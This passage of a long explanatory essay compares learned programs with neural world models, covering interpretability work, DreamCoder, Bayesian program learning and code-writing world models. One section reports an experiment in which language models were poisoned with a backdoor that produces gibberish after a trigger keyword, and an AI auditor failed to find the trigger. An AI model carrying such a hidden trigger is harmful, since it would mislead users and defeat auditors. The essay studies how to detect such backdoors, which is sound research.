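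Xuan expects language models to help by supplying names for such code, much as they can already make deliberately obscured code readable. Byrnes doubts that this will scale, and asks how anyone would automatically put English labels on a great physicist's intuitions about mathematics. A name supplied by a language model is also only a guess about what a variable represents, and a plausible but wrong name can do more harm than an uninformative one like `x7` because it can mislead the reader.

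Other critics thought that Wentworth had compared the wrong things. They argued that the sprinkler model is readable because a person wrote it, and that a neural network would be readable too if its designer had chosen the meaning of every neuron in advance. Wentworth replied that the variables in large programs written by people also drift away from what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs are examples of this. Wentworth added that the problem is much worse in a computer-generated program of the same size, and that nobody could write by hand everything that deep learning systems learn.

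Wentworth seems right about this, so whether a person wrote a model or a computer learned it matters more than whether it is a program or a neural network. That is awkward for program induction in particular, since its purpose is to have the computer write the program.

### Evidence that would count against each side

1a3orn predicts that any machine-learning model that predicts text as well as transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, will also be very difficult to interpret at first. A learned program that matched transformers at this and was easy to interpret from the start would refute the prediction and make Byrnes's version of the maxim much less plausible.

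A smaller result would still weaken the label argument. Suppose a learned program and a neural network predict equally well, and researchers remove every label from the program. People who have never seen either model then try to work out what each model's hidden parts represent, and the researchers check their answers by changing those parts and observing the effects. If people did much better with the program, they must have been able to learn something from its structure without the labels.

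The supporters' case would be weaker if learned programs gained unlabeled parts as quickly as neural networks when both were applied to broader subjects. It would also be weaker if readers were just as confident in a program whose names were plausible but wrong, with rain and sprinkler swapped for example, and didn't notice the error. Their sense of understanding would then have come from the names, as McDermott warned.

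## The case for neural world models, inspected after training

If a general world model would be too large to read in any form, a difficult search for programs may not be worthwhile. The alternative is to train neural networks to model the world and then work on understanding them. Supporters can point to a long record of simple methods with plenty of computing power beating systems built on human insight.

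### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), drew a general rule from that record in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers who build their own knowledge into a system make quick gains that later level off, while general methods keep improving as computing power gets cheaper. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat world champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks later replaced hand-designed features in computer vision. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so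 researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

Sutton expects two methods to keep scaling, search and learning, and program induction uses both, so the lesson doesn't rule out learning programs. It does count against the hand-designed languages that help make learned programs readable, such as the one for time series, because their designers decide in advance how to describe the data. But Sutton's examples concern only performance. A chess program can win without anyone understanding its moves, and Sutton gives no reason to think that more computation would make them easier to understand.

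### Why gradient descent has the easier search

Suppose a model predicts y by multiplying x by an adjustable number, or parameter, a. When x is 2, the right answer is 6, but a starts at 1, so the model predicts 2 and its squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to a is −16, so raising a slightly will reduce the error. Raising a by 1.6, one tenth of the slope's size, moves it to 2.6, and the error falls to 0.64. This method, called gradient descent, works for billions of parameters at once, and finding all the slopes takes only a few times as much computation as making the prediction.

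Errors give a search through programs much less guidance. If x is 2 and the correct program is `x * 3`, the program `x + 3` gives 5 instead of 6, which is close. But there is no program halfway between the two, and the size of the error doesn't indicate that the plus sign is wrong.

*Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction* (Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2017) combined the two kinds of search. Its system used gradient descent to tune the numbers in a program, but it still had to find the program's structure by trying candidates, starting with the most promising. The gradients helped it choose which part of a program to expand, but not what to put there. If ten functions fit there and each takes two arguments, the system has 40 new candidates to try, and it must tune the numbers in each.

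Networks also suit tasks that nobody knows how to state as rules. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the parameters of a small digit-recognizing network directly, without any training images. Astra designed detectors for strokes and loops and matched them against several versions of each digit. Its networks were right about 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average training image of each digit scored 82%, and a trained network of the same shape scored 97%. The comparison favors the methods that used training images, and a program learned from the same images might do much better than Astra's rules. Still, the result shows that a general description of digits leaves out much of the information that helps to recognize them.

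### What neural world models can do in 2026

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a neural world model of the video game Minecraft and then trained an agent, Dreamer 4, inside it. The model learned mostly from videos with no record of the player's actions, and needed only a small amount of data that included them. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practicing in the real game. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, chosen from raw pixels. The world model runs in real time on a single graphics processor.

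Other models generate worlds for people to explore. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, its newest model turns text or an image into a photorealistic world that responds in real time. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, add that it generates sound. But Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, reports that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can drift. A visitor might leave a castle and return to find an extra tower. A program that stored the castle's towers in a list would avoid this error, because the list would change only when code changed it.

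World models can also work in text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team, describes two language models that simulate seven kinds of environment for AI agents, including a command-line terminal, a search engine and an Android phone. The larger has 397 billion parameters, and the training data included more than 10 million records of agents interacting with real environments. Given a command and the history so far, the models predict what the computer will display. Users can set conditions, such as a nearly full disk that makes an installation fail. Agents that trained in these simulations improved more than agents that trained only in real environments. The models write out their reasoning before each prediction, and people can read it, but it may not reflect the underlying computation.

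A real terminal is already a program, so a learned simulation of one is mainly useful for creating unusual situations. The case for a neural model is stronger when developers can't run or specify the environment. The Qwen Team mentions proprietary systems and irreversible operations. Search results are another example, because they depend on what millions of people have written, and no short set of rules would predict them.

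But good predictions don't prove that a network has learned a coherent model. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. A street map would have made rerouting easy, but the model had apparently learned a patchwork of local rules instead. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that coherent world models will form inside networks trained on enough varied data. If that doesn't happen, people who inspect a network may not find a coherent model in it.

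### How inspection after training works

Researchers can record every parameter and intermediate number in a network, but interpreting them is difficult. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, researchers look for internal activity that correlates with something recognizable. They then change or remove the part of the network responsible for that activity and check whether the network's behavior changes as expected. If it does, that can be evidence of grounding.

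Goworek and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders, a common technique, find millions of separate features in a language model, far more than anyone can read. They hope AI agents will take over the repetitive parts of the work.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) automated one such task for attention heads, the components of a language model that set how much information each word takes from other words. They gave another language model examples of each head's attention pattern and asked it to write a Python function that would reproduce the pattern from the text alone. Functions for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150. Across three models of up to 3 billion parameters, replacing the original patterns in a quarter of the heads with those the functions produced raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little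 as 16% on average.

The functions reproduce only where a head attends, and the network still computes what information the head passes on, so the researchers haven't turned a quarter of each model into readable code. They replaced the best-matched heads first, and many heads attend mostly to the first word. In one model, switching off up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with functions. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of the remaining heads have no good match.

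### Getting a whole program out of a network

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) went further and replaced entire networks with Python programs. The researchers used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward as memory. For each task, they looked for the smallest network that made no mistakes in testing, then recorded its memory on many inputs. In a network that adds binary numbers, the recorded values formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit. After replacing the clusters with these bits, the researchers could describe the network as a table of rules and search for short formulas that fit the table.

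The resulting program adds column by column and carries, as people do on paper. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that it works for any binary numbers. Gradient descent had already found the algorithm, so the program search only had to find small formulas. This is an example of Ruthenis's point that the process that produces a symbolic model need not be symbolic.

The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. This rate excludes tasks that the networks failed to learn perfectly. The networks were also tiny. The largest carried 81 numbers in memory, and 16 tasks needed only one number. Some extractions failed because the memory values were too noisy to convert to whole numbers. Others failed because the network used continuous quantities, for example to track which number had appeared most often.

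Even a correctly extracted program can be hard to read. One network learned to add its last five inputs, and the first program extracted from it contained lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. When the researchers simplified the network mathematically before extracting the code, the program computed the same sums by just storing five numbers and returning `a+b+c+d+e`.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) showed how to rewrite small transformers as programs in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They then removed the parts that made little difference to the answers. For one network that finds the most common character in a string, the full translation would have 16,201,616 lines, and the simplified program has three. The length of the full translation supports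 1a3orn's argument that rewriting a model in another form doesn't by itself make it understandable.

Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program and the network gave the same answers on at least 90% of inputs. They succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which a network could handle inputs longer than those in its training data. They also succeeded on nine of 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as balanced brackets. They failed on the three tasks and three languages for which no network learned to handle longer inputs. This fits the Manhattan example, since a network that has learned one general rule should be easier to summarize than one with a patchwork of special cases. But Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied. They find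 it more plausible that parts of one would.

### What a partial reading leaves open

The main objection to inspecting networks after training is that understanding part of a network doesn't show what the rest does. Finding a component that tracks trees shows that the network tracks trees, but the network may do many other things. Similarly, a 90% match on ordinary inputs is weak evidence about rare ones. The worst case is a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only after a particular trigger, because ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

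Goworek and colleagues tested this with pairs of 190-million-parameter language models. They poisoned one model in each pair so that it would write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra could read the parameters but not run any code, and had to say which model was poisoned. It was right in all 10 runs when the researchers mixed the poison in throughout training. When they added it at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck.

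Astra never found the keyword. In the first case, it blamed some rarely used symbols that were probably traces of the gibberish, and in the second it mostly concluded that someone had trained the model to stop writing early. An auditor who trusted these explanations would have blocked the wrong trigger and left the real one in place. Astra made similar mistakes with game-playing networks. Given a network that plays Whac-A-Mole, it correctly worked out that there were nine holes in a three-by-three grid, but it thought the player collected moles by stepping on them. Astra might do better with programming tools, so these results are a poor guide to the limits of inspection. They do show that an inspector can recognize a suspicious network, or correctly describe the layout of the game it plays, and still be wrong about what the network does.

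Astra's own hand-written networks were much easier to read. Two AI models independently translated one of them, which plays Breakout, into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra had planned the network as a set of rules and used only 815 of its 20,486 parameters. This supports the view that deliberate design matters more to readability than whether the model is a network or a program.

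Readers only partly understand large programs too, but ordinary code often shows which variables a function can change, so they can rule out some effects without reading the rest. A transformer has few comparable boundaries. Each layer adds its results to a shared set of numbers that all later layers can use, and the many possible routes through the layers make the full translation so long.

The objection no longer applies if people extract a complete program and run it instead of the network, as they could with Michaud and colleagues' binary adder. Nobody has done this for anything like Dreamer 4 or Genie 4. If the extraction from a model of that size were incomplete, people would have to choose between a capable network they only partly understand and a readable program that has lost some of what the network learned.

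## How far Bayesian search for programs has reached

If a search could find a program directly, nobody would need to extract one from a neural network. Plain search fails because the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length, so researchers have tried to narrow the search. At first they built in extensive knowledge of one subject. Later systems added to their own programming languages as they learned, and more recent ones use a language model to guess the program.

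### Learning a character from a single example

The best-known early success was in handwriting. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum introduced Bayesian program learning (BPL), which learns a new written character from one picture of it. BPL represents the character as a short probabilistic program for drawing it. The parts of the program are strokes, each lasting from the moment the pen touches the page until it lifts. Strokes consist of subparts, which are simple movements separated by brief pauses. Relations state where each stroke begins: at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of the others. A program for a capital T might look like this:

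```
stroke 1: straight movement to the right, starting near the top left
stroke 2: straight movement down, starting halfway along stroke 1
```

Running the program twice gives two slightly different letters, because each run adds random variation to the pen's path, the size and position of the drawing, and the ink. For a single image, the model multiplies three probabilities:

P(character, drawing, image) = P(character) × P(drawing | character) × P(image | drawing)

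The first part of the model is a prior over characters that favors common pen movements and combinations. The second allows for differences between one drawing of a T and the next, and the third describes how a pen path turns into pixels.

To get from a picture to a program, BPL first thins the ink to lines one pixel wide. It then moves an imaginary pen along these lines at random, with smooth turns more likely, to produce up to 150 candidate ways of drawing the character. It scores the candidates and fine-tunes the best few. To judge whether a second picture shows the same character, it adjusts these programs to fit the new picture and calculates how probable that picture would be.

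Lake and colleagues tested BPL on Omniglot, a dataset they had collected of 1,623 characters from 50 real and fictional alphabets. Paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk drew the characters, and the researchers recorded both the pen movements and the finished images. BPL learned about handwriting in general from 30 of the alphabets. In the main test, it saw one image of a character from a new alphabet and had to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

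| | Errors after training on 30 alphabets | Errors after training on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0% to 4.3% |
| BPL limited to one continuous stroke | 14.0% | not tested |
| Convolutional network (a standard neural network for images) | 13.5% | 22.3% to 24.0% |
| Siamese network (a neural network trained to compare two images) | 8.0% | not tested |

People had an error rate of 4.5%. BPL's was lower, but the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so the comparison doesn't show that BPL recognizes characters better than people can. The more striking result is how little training BPL needed. When trained on five alphabets instead of 30, it made only slightly more errors, while the convolutional network made many more.

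The same programs can also draw characters. In one experiment, people and BPL were each given a new character and produced nine more examples of it, and human judges tried to pick out BPL's set. The judges were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance. When judges watched videos of the characters being drawn, they were right 59% of the time, so BPL's choice and order of strokes were a little less convincing than its finished drawings. Judges did no better than chance at identifying new characters that BPL invented to match an unfamiliar alphabet. The neural networks that only classified images could not do any of these tasks.

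### How much of the answer people had supplied

According to the *Supplementary Material* (2015) to the paper, Lake and colleagues built strokes and pauses into BPL, along with the type of curve for each movement, the four relations and a model of how ink spreads. They also designed the search specifically for line drawings. BPL learned a set of 1,250 basic movements, extracted from about 55,000 recorded ones, and statistics such as which movements tend to follow each other and where strokes usually begin. It learned these from the pen recordings, which contain information that the images don't.

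The search therefore only had to work out which strokes would produce a picture, because the researchers had already built in the idea that strokes produced it. BPL chooses the strokes and relations but cannot write a new loop or a new kind of relation, so its programs are closer to completed forms than to ordinary code. Lake and colleagues describe the causal part of the model as "prewired". They add that BPL has no explicit knowledge of symmetry, parallel lines, or optional features such as the bar through a 7. BPL is good evidence that a program with the right structure can learn from one example, but much weaker evidence that a search can find that structure.

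Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed what other researchers had done with the dataset. Many had switched to an easier test in which the 20 characters come from different alphabets, and had enlarged the training data by rotating characters to create new ones. A leading neural method had an error rate of 4.0% under these conditions. When Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original test, its error rate was 13.7%, or about 30% with only five training alphabets. One network reached 1.5% on characters from the same alphabet, which is better than BPL, but it relied on rotated and distorted copies of the training images. Nobody had attempted all five of the original tasks, from recognizing characters to inventing them, with a single new model.

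Their complaint about the easier test is fair, but the original comparison was also unequal, because BPL had the pen recordings and a hand-built theory of handwriting, while most of the networks had only images. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that most published work still used the easier test, and Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022), in *OmniPrint*, describe recent methods as almost perfect on Omniglot. BPL's more durable advantages are that it needs little training and can use one representation for several tasks.

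### A system that extends its own language

Adapting BPL to another subject would need another team of experts to design its parts and relations. DreamCoder, a system by Ellis and colleagues, aims to learn such expertise itself. It starts with general-purpose building blocks and a set of tasks, typically 100 to 200. From these it develops a library of new building blocks, L, and a neural network, Q, that predicts which blocks a task is likely to need. It learns by repeating three phases. In the formulas below, x is a task and p is a program.

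**Wake.** For each task, find the program that maximizes

P(x | p) × P(p | L)

This is Bayes' rule again, but the prior now depends on the library, so a program becomes more probable when the library contains a shorter way to write it. For most tasks, P(x | p) is 1 if the program gives the right outputs and 0 if it doesn't. The system first tries the programs that Q ranks highest and keeps up to five solutions for each task.

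**Abstraction.** Find the library that maximizes

P(L) × ∏ₓ max P(x | p) × P(p | L)

The ∏ sign means multiplying over all the solved tasks, and the maximum is over different ways of rewriting each task's solution. The best library minimizes the total description length, which is the number of bits needed to write the library and all the solutions that use it. A new building block lengthens the library once but shortens every program that uses it, so a block is worth adding only if the system can reuse it.

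**Dreaming.** Train the neural network so that

Q(p | x) ≈ P(p | x, L)

About a hundred tasks are too few to train a neural network, so DreamCoder generates more. It assembles a random program from the library, runs it to produce a problem, and then searches for the best solution to that problem. Half of the network's training comes from these generated tasks and half from real ones. Many programs do the same thing, so DreamCoder trains the network on only the best solution found for each problem, which makes the network less likely to propose equivalent programs.

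### How rewriting code reveals a new function

The abstraction phase is more than a search for repeated text. Suppose DreamCoder has found one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number:

```
double(list)   = if list is empty: []
                 else: join(first + first, double(rest))

decrease(list) = if list is empty: []
                 else: join(first - 1, decrease(rest))
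```

Here `first` is the first number in the list and `rest` is everything after it. The programs have the same structure, but `first + first` and `first - 1` don't have an obvious common form. DreamCoder can rewrite the first expression as "the function that turns z into z + z, applied to `first`". It can rewrite the second as "the function that turns z into z - 1, applied to `first`". The only remaining difference is which function to apply, so the system can make the function an input, f:

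```
map(f, list)   = if list is empty: []
                 else: join(f(first), map(f, rest))
```

Programmers call this function `map`, and each of the original programs is now a single call to it. Finding it was hard because there were about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the two programs. DreamCoder stored the pieces these rewritings shared only once, which produced a structure with about a million nodes that took minutes to compute. Ellis and colleagues still had to limit each rewriting to three steps, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps.

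New functions can then build on earlier ones. On list problems, DreamCoder first learned `filter`, which keeps only the items that meet a condition. It used `filter` to build a function that finds the largest number in a list, and used that function to build one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the nth largest number for each n in turn. With the learned library, the sorting program takes five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under 10 minutes. In the starting language, the same program takes 32 calls, and brute force would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

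DreamCoder could make this sequence of small searches because its training tasks included easier problems that led to the intermediate functions. The score rewards short programs, and the resulting program is short but sorts long lists slowly because it searches the list again for every position.

### What DreamCoder learned

Learning greatly improved DreamCoder's performance on text editing. In a typical task, the system is given an example in which "Alan Turing" becomes "A.T." and has to find a program that turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". With 10 minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 test problems before training and 79.6% after training on 128 others. Its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. The test problems came from a 2017 competition in which the best entry solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem. DreamCoder solved 84.3% with the same resources.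 It used a single learned library instead of the different hand-designed building blocks that the competition supplied for each problem.

To test DreamCoder on physics, Ellis and colleagues took 60 laws and mathematical identities from exam revision sheets and generated numerical examples of each. DreamCoder started with arithmetic and basic list operations such as `map`, and found 93% of the formulas after eight rounds of learning. It first built up operations on vectors, such as adding them and measuring their length, and then learned a general form for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law of electric force. This reuse is impressive, but the researchers had already done much of a physicist's work by choosing the relevant quantities and generating the data from the correct equation, using units that make physical constants such as the strength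 of gravity equal to 1.

The most demanding experiment removed even `map` from the starting language. DreamCoder began with little more than the basic operations of 1959 Lisp, plus a way to write functions that call themselves. It solved all 20 introductory programming exercises in about five days on 64 CPUs, or roughly a year of CPU time. It rediscovered `fold`, which combines a list into one result, and `unfold`, which builds a list from a starting value, then defined its other recursive functions in terms of these two.

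Ellis and colleagues write that learning so much from so little is "unlikely to be our best route to AI", and suggest starting with richer resources, such as simulation engines or the standard libraries of modern programming languages. Their suggestion goes against Sutton's advice to build in only general methods. The amount of computation the experiment needed supports their view, at least for a system that searches as DreamCoder does. A richer language would make the first useful programs easier to find, but people would again have to decide what it should contain.

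Other experiments tested which parts of the system mattered. DreamCoder eventually solved nearly all the test problems in drawing pictures and building block towers. None of the alternatives solved more than 60%, including versions without the growing library or the neural guide. Across domains, the depth of the library (the number of layers of functions that build on one another) also correlated strongly with the share of tasks solved (r = 0.79). But library depth and solve rates both rise during training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that depth causes success. The comparisons with parts removed are better evidence.

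Most of these programs made no random choices. The exceptions included programs for text patterns, each of which DreamCoder learned from five example strings. From strings such as $5.70, $2.80 and $7.60, it learned a program that could generate new amounts such as $2.40. From strings such as -00:16:05.9 and -00:19:52.9, it learned one that generated -00:93:53.2. If these are times in hours, minutes and seconds, the 93 is invalid because minutes stop at 59. The program reproduced the arrangement of the digits but not this limit, which five examples may not have been enough to reveal.

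### Compressing longer programs

DreamCoder's method of rewriting code became impractical as programs got longer. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, replaced it with a tool called Stitch, which constructs the new function directly. They illustrate it with three small programs that compute these expressions:

```
3 + (2 + 4) * 2
3 + 4 * (3 + x)
2 * (3 + x * (2 + 1))
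```

The most useful function to extract is f(a, b) = 3 + a * b, which appears once in each expression. Stitch begins with an unfinished pattern and fills in one gap at a time. The pattern `3 + ?` matches four places, because the second expression also contains `3 + x`. The more detailed pattern `3 + ? * ?` matches only three. Filling a gap can never add a match, so the total size of the code at the current matches limits how much any completed version could save. If that limit is below the saving from the best function found so far, Stitch can discard the pattern and every pattern made by filling its gaps.

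On the programs from DreamCoder's own experiments, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder, used about a hundredth of the memory, and usually compressed the code at least as well. Bowers and colleagues then tried eight collections of 250 programs each, for tasks such as drawing furniture or building castles from blocks. The average program length ranged from 76 to 189 symbols across the collections. DreamCoder could not extract any functions from them, even with several hours and 256 gigabytes of memory. Stitch took less than 80 seconds per collection on average, and the functions it extracted shortened held-out programs by a factor of 2.6 to 11.6.

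Stitch gets some of this speed by comparing code as it is written, so it can miss patterns that appear only after the code is rewritten. In a test with five general functions, including `map` and `filter`, a prototype found three. It found all five when Bowers and colleagues added DreamCoder's scoring method and one step of its rewriting. This took about 50 minutes, compared with 63 hours for DreamCoder. Another tool from the same period, babble, can recognize that expressions such as 2 * 7 and 7 * 2 mean the same thing. According to Bowers and colleagues, babble runs at 10 to 100 times DreamCoder's speed.

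These advances speed up only the abstraction phase. The programs in the eight collections already existed, and Stitch searched them for shared parts. Its results show that a computer can organize programs of nearly 200 symbols into a library, but not that it can find programs that long from data.

### Using a language model to propose programs

*LILO*, mentioned earlier for its account of domain-specific languages, describes a system that changes the search itself. A language model reads a description of the task in English, the current library and some solved examples, then writes possible solutions. A DreamCoder-style search tries to solve the tasks as well, and Stitch compresses the results into a library, whose functions another language model names. The researchers tested LILO on editing strings, answering questions about simple scenes, and drawing. The figures are averages over three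 runs on test tasks:

| | String editing | Scene questions | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with task descriptions | 43.9% | 94.5% | 28.5% |
| Language model alone | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model plus search | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| LILO | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

Solve rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. DreamCoder's results were nearly perfect in its original experiments, but it scored low on later drawing tasks that were deliberately harder.

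The language model made the largest difference in string editing, where its prior knowledge was useful. Many of the tasks involve vowels, for example. A search that starts with single letters has to consider 26⁵ combinations, about 12 million, to discover the set a, e, i, o and u, but a language model's training text mentions vowels many times. Using the model was also relatively cheap. According to *LILO*, one round of proposals for a domain cost about as much as 48 CPU-hours of DreamCoder's search, whereas DreamCoder can need more than two CPU-months to learn one domain.

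The table gives less support to library learning. The full system gained less than one percentage point over a language model plus search in two of the domains. In drawing it gained 11 points on average, but its results there had a standard deviation of 22 points over the three runs, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the libraries help. The researchers took each system's final library and ran an ordinary search with it, without a language model or task descriptions. With only the starting building blocks, this search solved 22% of the string-editing tasks, 29% of the scene questions and 1% of the drawings. It solved 64%, 93% and 41% with LILO's libraries, and 42%, 92% and 31% with DreamCoder's. Learned libraries clearly help when the search has to rely on them, but it is less clear how much they add when a capable language model is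 also available.

LILO used Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, to write its programs. Today's models write much better code, so LILO's solve rates are a poor guide to what a similar system could achieve now. A more lasting limitation is that LILO received instructions such as "a small 8 gon" or "if there is vowel replace that with s", which nearly specify the program. Someone learning how an unfamiliar environment works has only observations, not a description of the rule behind them. Later systems such as PoE-World do use language models to write code from observations of a game.

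### From separate tasks to events

*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (Balogh, 2026) brings library learning closer to world modeling by applying DreamCoder's cycle to events. It represents each event as two lists of facts, one from before the event and one from after. If John gives Mary a book, "John has the book" disappears and "Mary has the book" appears. The system starts with four operations: adding a fact, removing one, changing a value, and moving a property from one thing to another. It then looks for more specific operations that would shorten its descriptions of many events. In a set of artificial examples, an operation for transferring possession shortened the descriptions of 110 events by one unit each. Adding it to the library took five units, so the total description became shorter.

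Several learned operations resemble those the AI researcher Roger Schank proposed in 1972 as the basic elements of human actions, such as transferring possession, moving and passing on information. Balogh also used ATOMIC, a collection of commonsense statements about everyday events. Schank's operations could explain only 10% of those events, while the learned library could explain all of them. A library learned from ATOMIC also worked on GLUCOSE, a dataset of explanations based on short stories, and vice versa. Switching libraries added less than one bit per event. Balogh takes this as evidence that the operations reflect the structure of events rather than the peculiarities of one dataset.

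The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The learned library explained every event, but the four starting operations could already do that because they can describe any change in the facts. The most common operations found in the real data were changes in what someone wants, feels or is. But Balogh's software had already converted the text into facts labeled `wants`, `feels` and `is`, so the system partly recovered categories that a person had supplied. Balogh also converted both datasets into the same format, which makes the successful transfer less surprising. The compression does show which of these categories are common enough to justify their own operation.

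The library also can't predict anything by itself. It provides a short description of a change when the situations before and after are both known, whereas a world model has to predict the later situation from the earlier one and an action. To make such predictions, the library would need rules about when each operation applies, such as that John can't give away a book he doesn't have.

### How far these results scale

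The experiments are small by the standards of modern machine learning. DreamCoder's tasks total just over 1,000 across the seven domains for which Ellis and colleagues give a count, and LILO's largest domain has 991. The programs are also short. In LILO's three domains, the reference solutions to the test tasks average 28 to 41 elements, depending on the domain, when written in the starting language. Larger experiments might produce much better libraries, but the existing ones don't show how quickly the methods would improve with more data and computing power.

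Faster computers and better guides alone won't be enough, because the number of possible programs still grows exponentially with their length. One method that Ellis and colleagues compared with DreamCoder tested up to 400 million programs per task in 24 hours. At this speed, with a neural guide that left only five plausible choices at each step, a search could check every ten-part program in 35 minutes, but checking every 20-part program would take about 650 years. To find longer programs, the system has to learn building blocks that let it write a 20-part program with only ten or five parts.

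A system that solves nothing at the start has no programs to compress, so its library can't grow. The text-editing experiment began with a solve rate of only 3.7%, but that gave the system some programs to compress. The training tasks also need to cover the intermediate steps, as they did for sorting. In these experiments, researchers chose the tasks and separated them from one another. The world doesn't come as a sequence of separate tasks, so anyone who wanted to learn a general model of it this way would have to create the tasks or find a way to extract them from raw data. Ruthenis's agenda faces much the same problem, where it is called dataset-assembly.

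The starting language matters too. BPL started with strokes, DreamCoder's drawing tasks started with a pen and operations on angles and distances, and Balogh's events started as facts with named relations. Even the experiment with minimal Lisp used lists and numbers as data, so it avoided having to recognize objects in raw observations. DreamCoder used images in its drawing and tower-building tasks, where a neural network helped it choose programs, but the images showed clean lines and blocks. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that much real-world data is far messier, and expect program induction to need to rely more on probabilistic and neural methods to handle it.

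Most of the tasks didn't require a world model. Sorting a list or abbreviating a name has a correct answer that a few examples can specify, and the task ends once the program gives that answer. BPL does model how its data were produced, and DreamCoder's physics formulas describe real regularities. But neither system had to predict how a changing, partly hidden environment would respond to a series of actions.

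## World models written as code by language models

A video game player has to predict how a changing world will respond to each action, which those systems did not do. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, an agent that learned games by program induction before language models could write useful code. EMPA had a language for describing a game's objects, its characters and how they interact. It used Bayesian inference to find the program for the game it was playing, then ran that program in simulation to decide what to explore and how to win. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned within minutes of play, about as efficiently as people, and it coped well with new levels.

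But *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) points out that systems of this kind did well on benchmarks designed together with their special-purpose languages. A language model trained on large amounts of ordinary code can instead make plausible guesses in Python, which can express any rule a computer can follow.

### Writing, running and repairing code

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to use a language model for world modeling. The language model can predict each next state itself, as the Qwen Team's simulators do, or it can write a program that serves as the world model. Planning with the second option also takes little compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an agent planning with the finished code only has to run Python and makes no further calls to the language model.

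The code comes from a cycle of guessing and checking. Suppose an agent has recorded what happened each time it acted in a small maze, and a language model proposes this rule:

```
def step(state, action):
    if action == "open" and state.facing == "door":
        state.door = "open"
    return state
```

The rule fails its replay check on a recording in which the door stayed shut when the agent tried it without a key. The software sends that failure back to the language model, which adds `and state.has_key` to the condition. The failure shows which line to change, and the language model can use its general knowledge of doors and keys to fix it. In a blind search, the failure would have shown only that the candidate rule was wrong.

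WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) writes and revises a world model as code while the agent explores. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026), which adapted WorldCoder for a comparison, describes the steps. The agent first acts at random, and then a language model writes one function for how the world changes and another for rewards. After that, the agent mostly follows plans made with this code. The language model revises the code when a prediction fails or when the agent can't find a plan that reaches its goal, since a goal that looks impossible may mean that the code is missing something.

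According to *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), WorldCoder keeps its drafts in a tree and picks one to repair at random, favoring those that already explain much of the data or have had few repairs. Dainese, Merler and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, used a similar tree with three moves: generate new code, improve code that runs, and fix code that crashes. Their system worked from a written description of each task and about ten recorded trajectories (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), and did not explore.

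Both systems write a single program for the whole environment. Piriyakulkij and colleagues observe that such programs had succeeded only in text games and simple grid worlds. WorldCoder also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. A perfect replay score is weak evidence that a model is accurate if the model was repaired until it passed, so *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes a system for the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, tests its programs on separate recordings.

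### PoE-World's product of small programs

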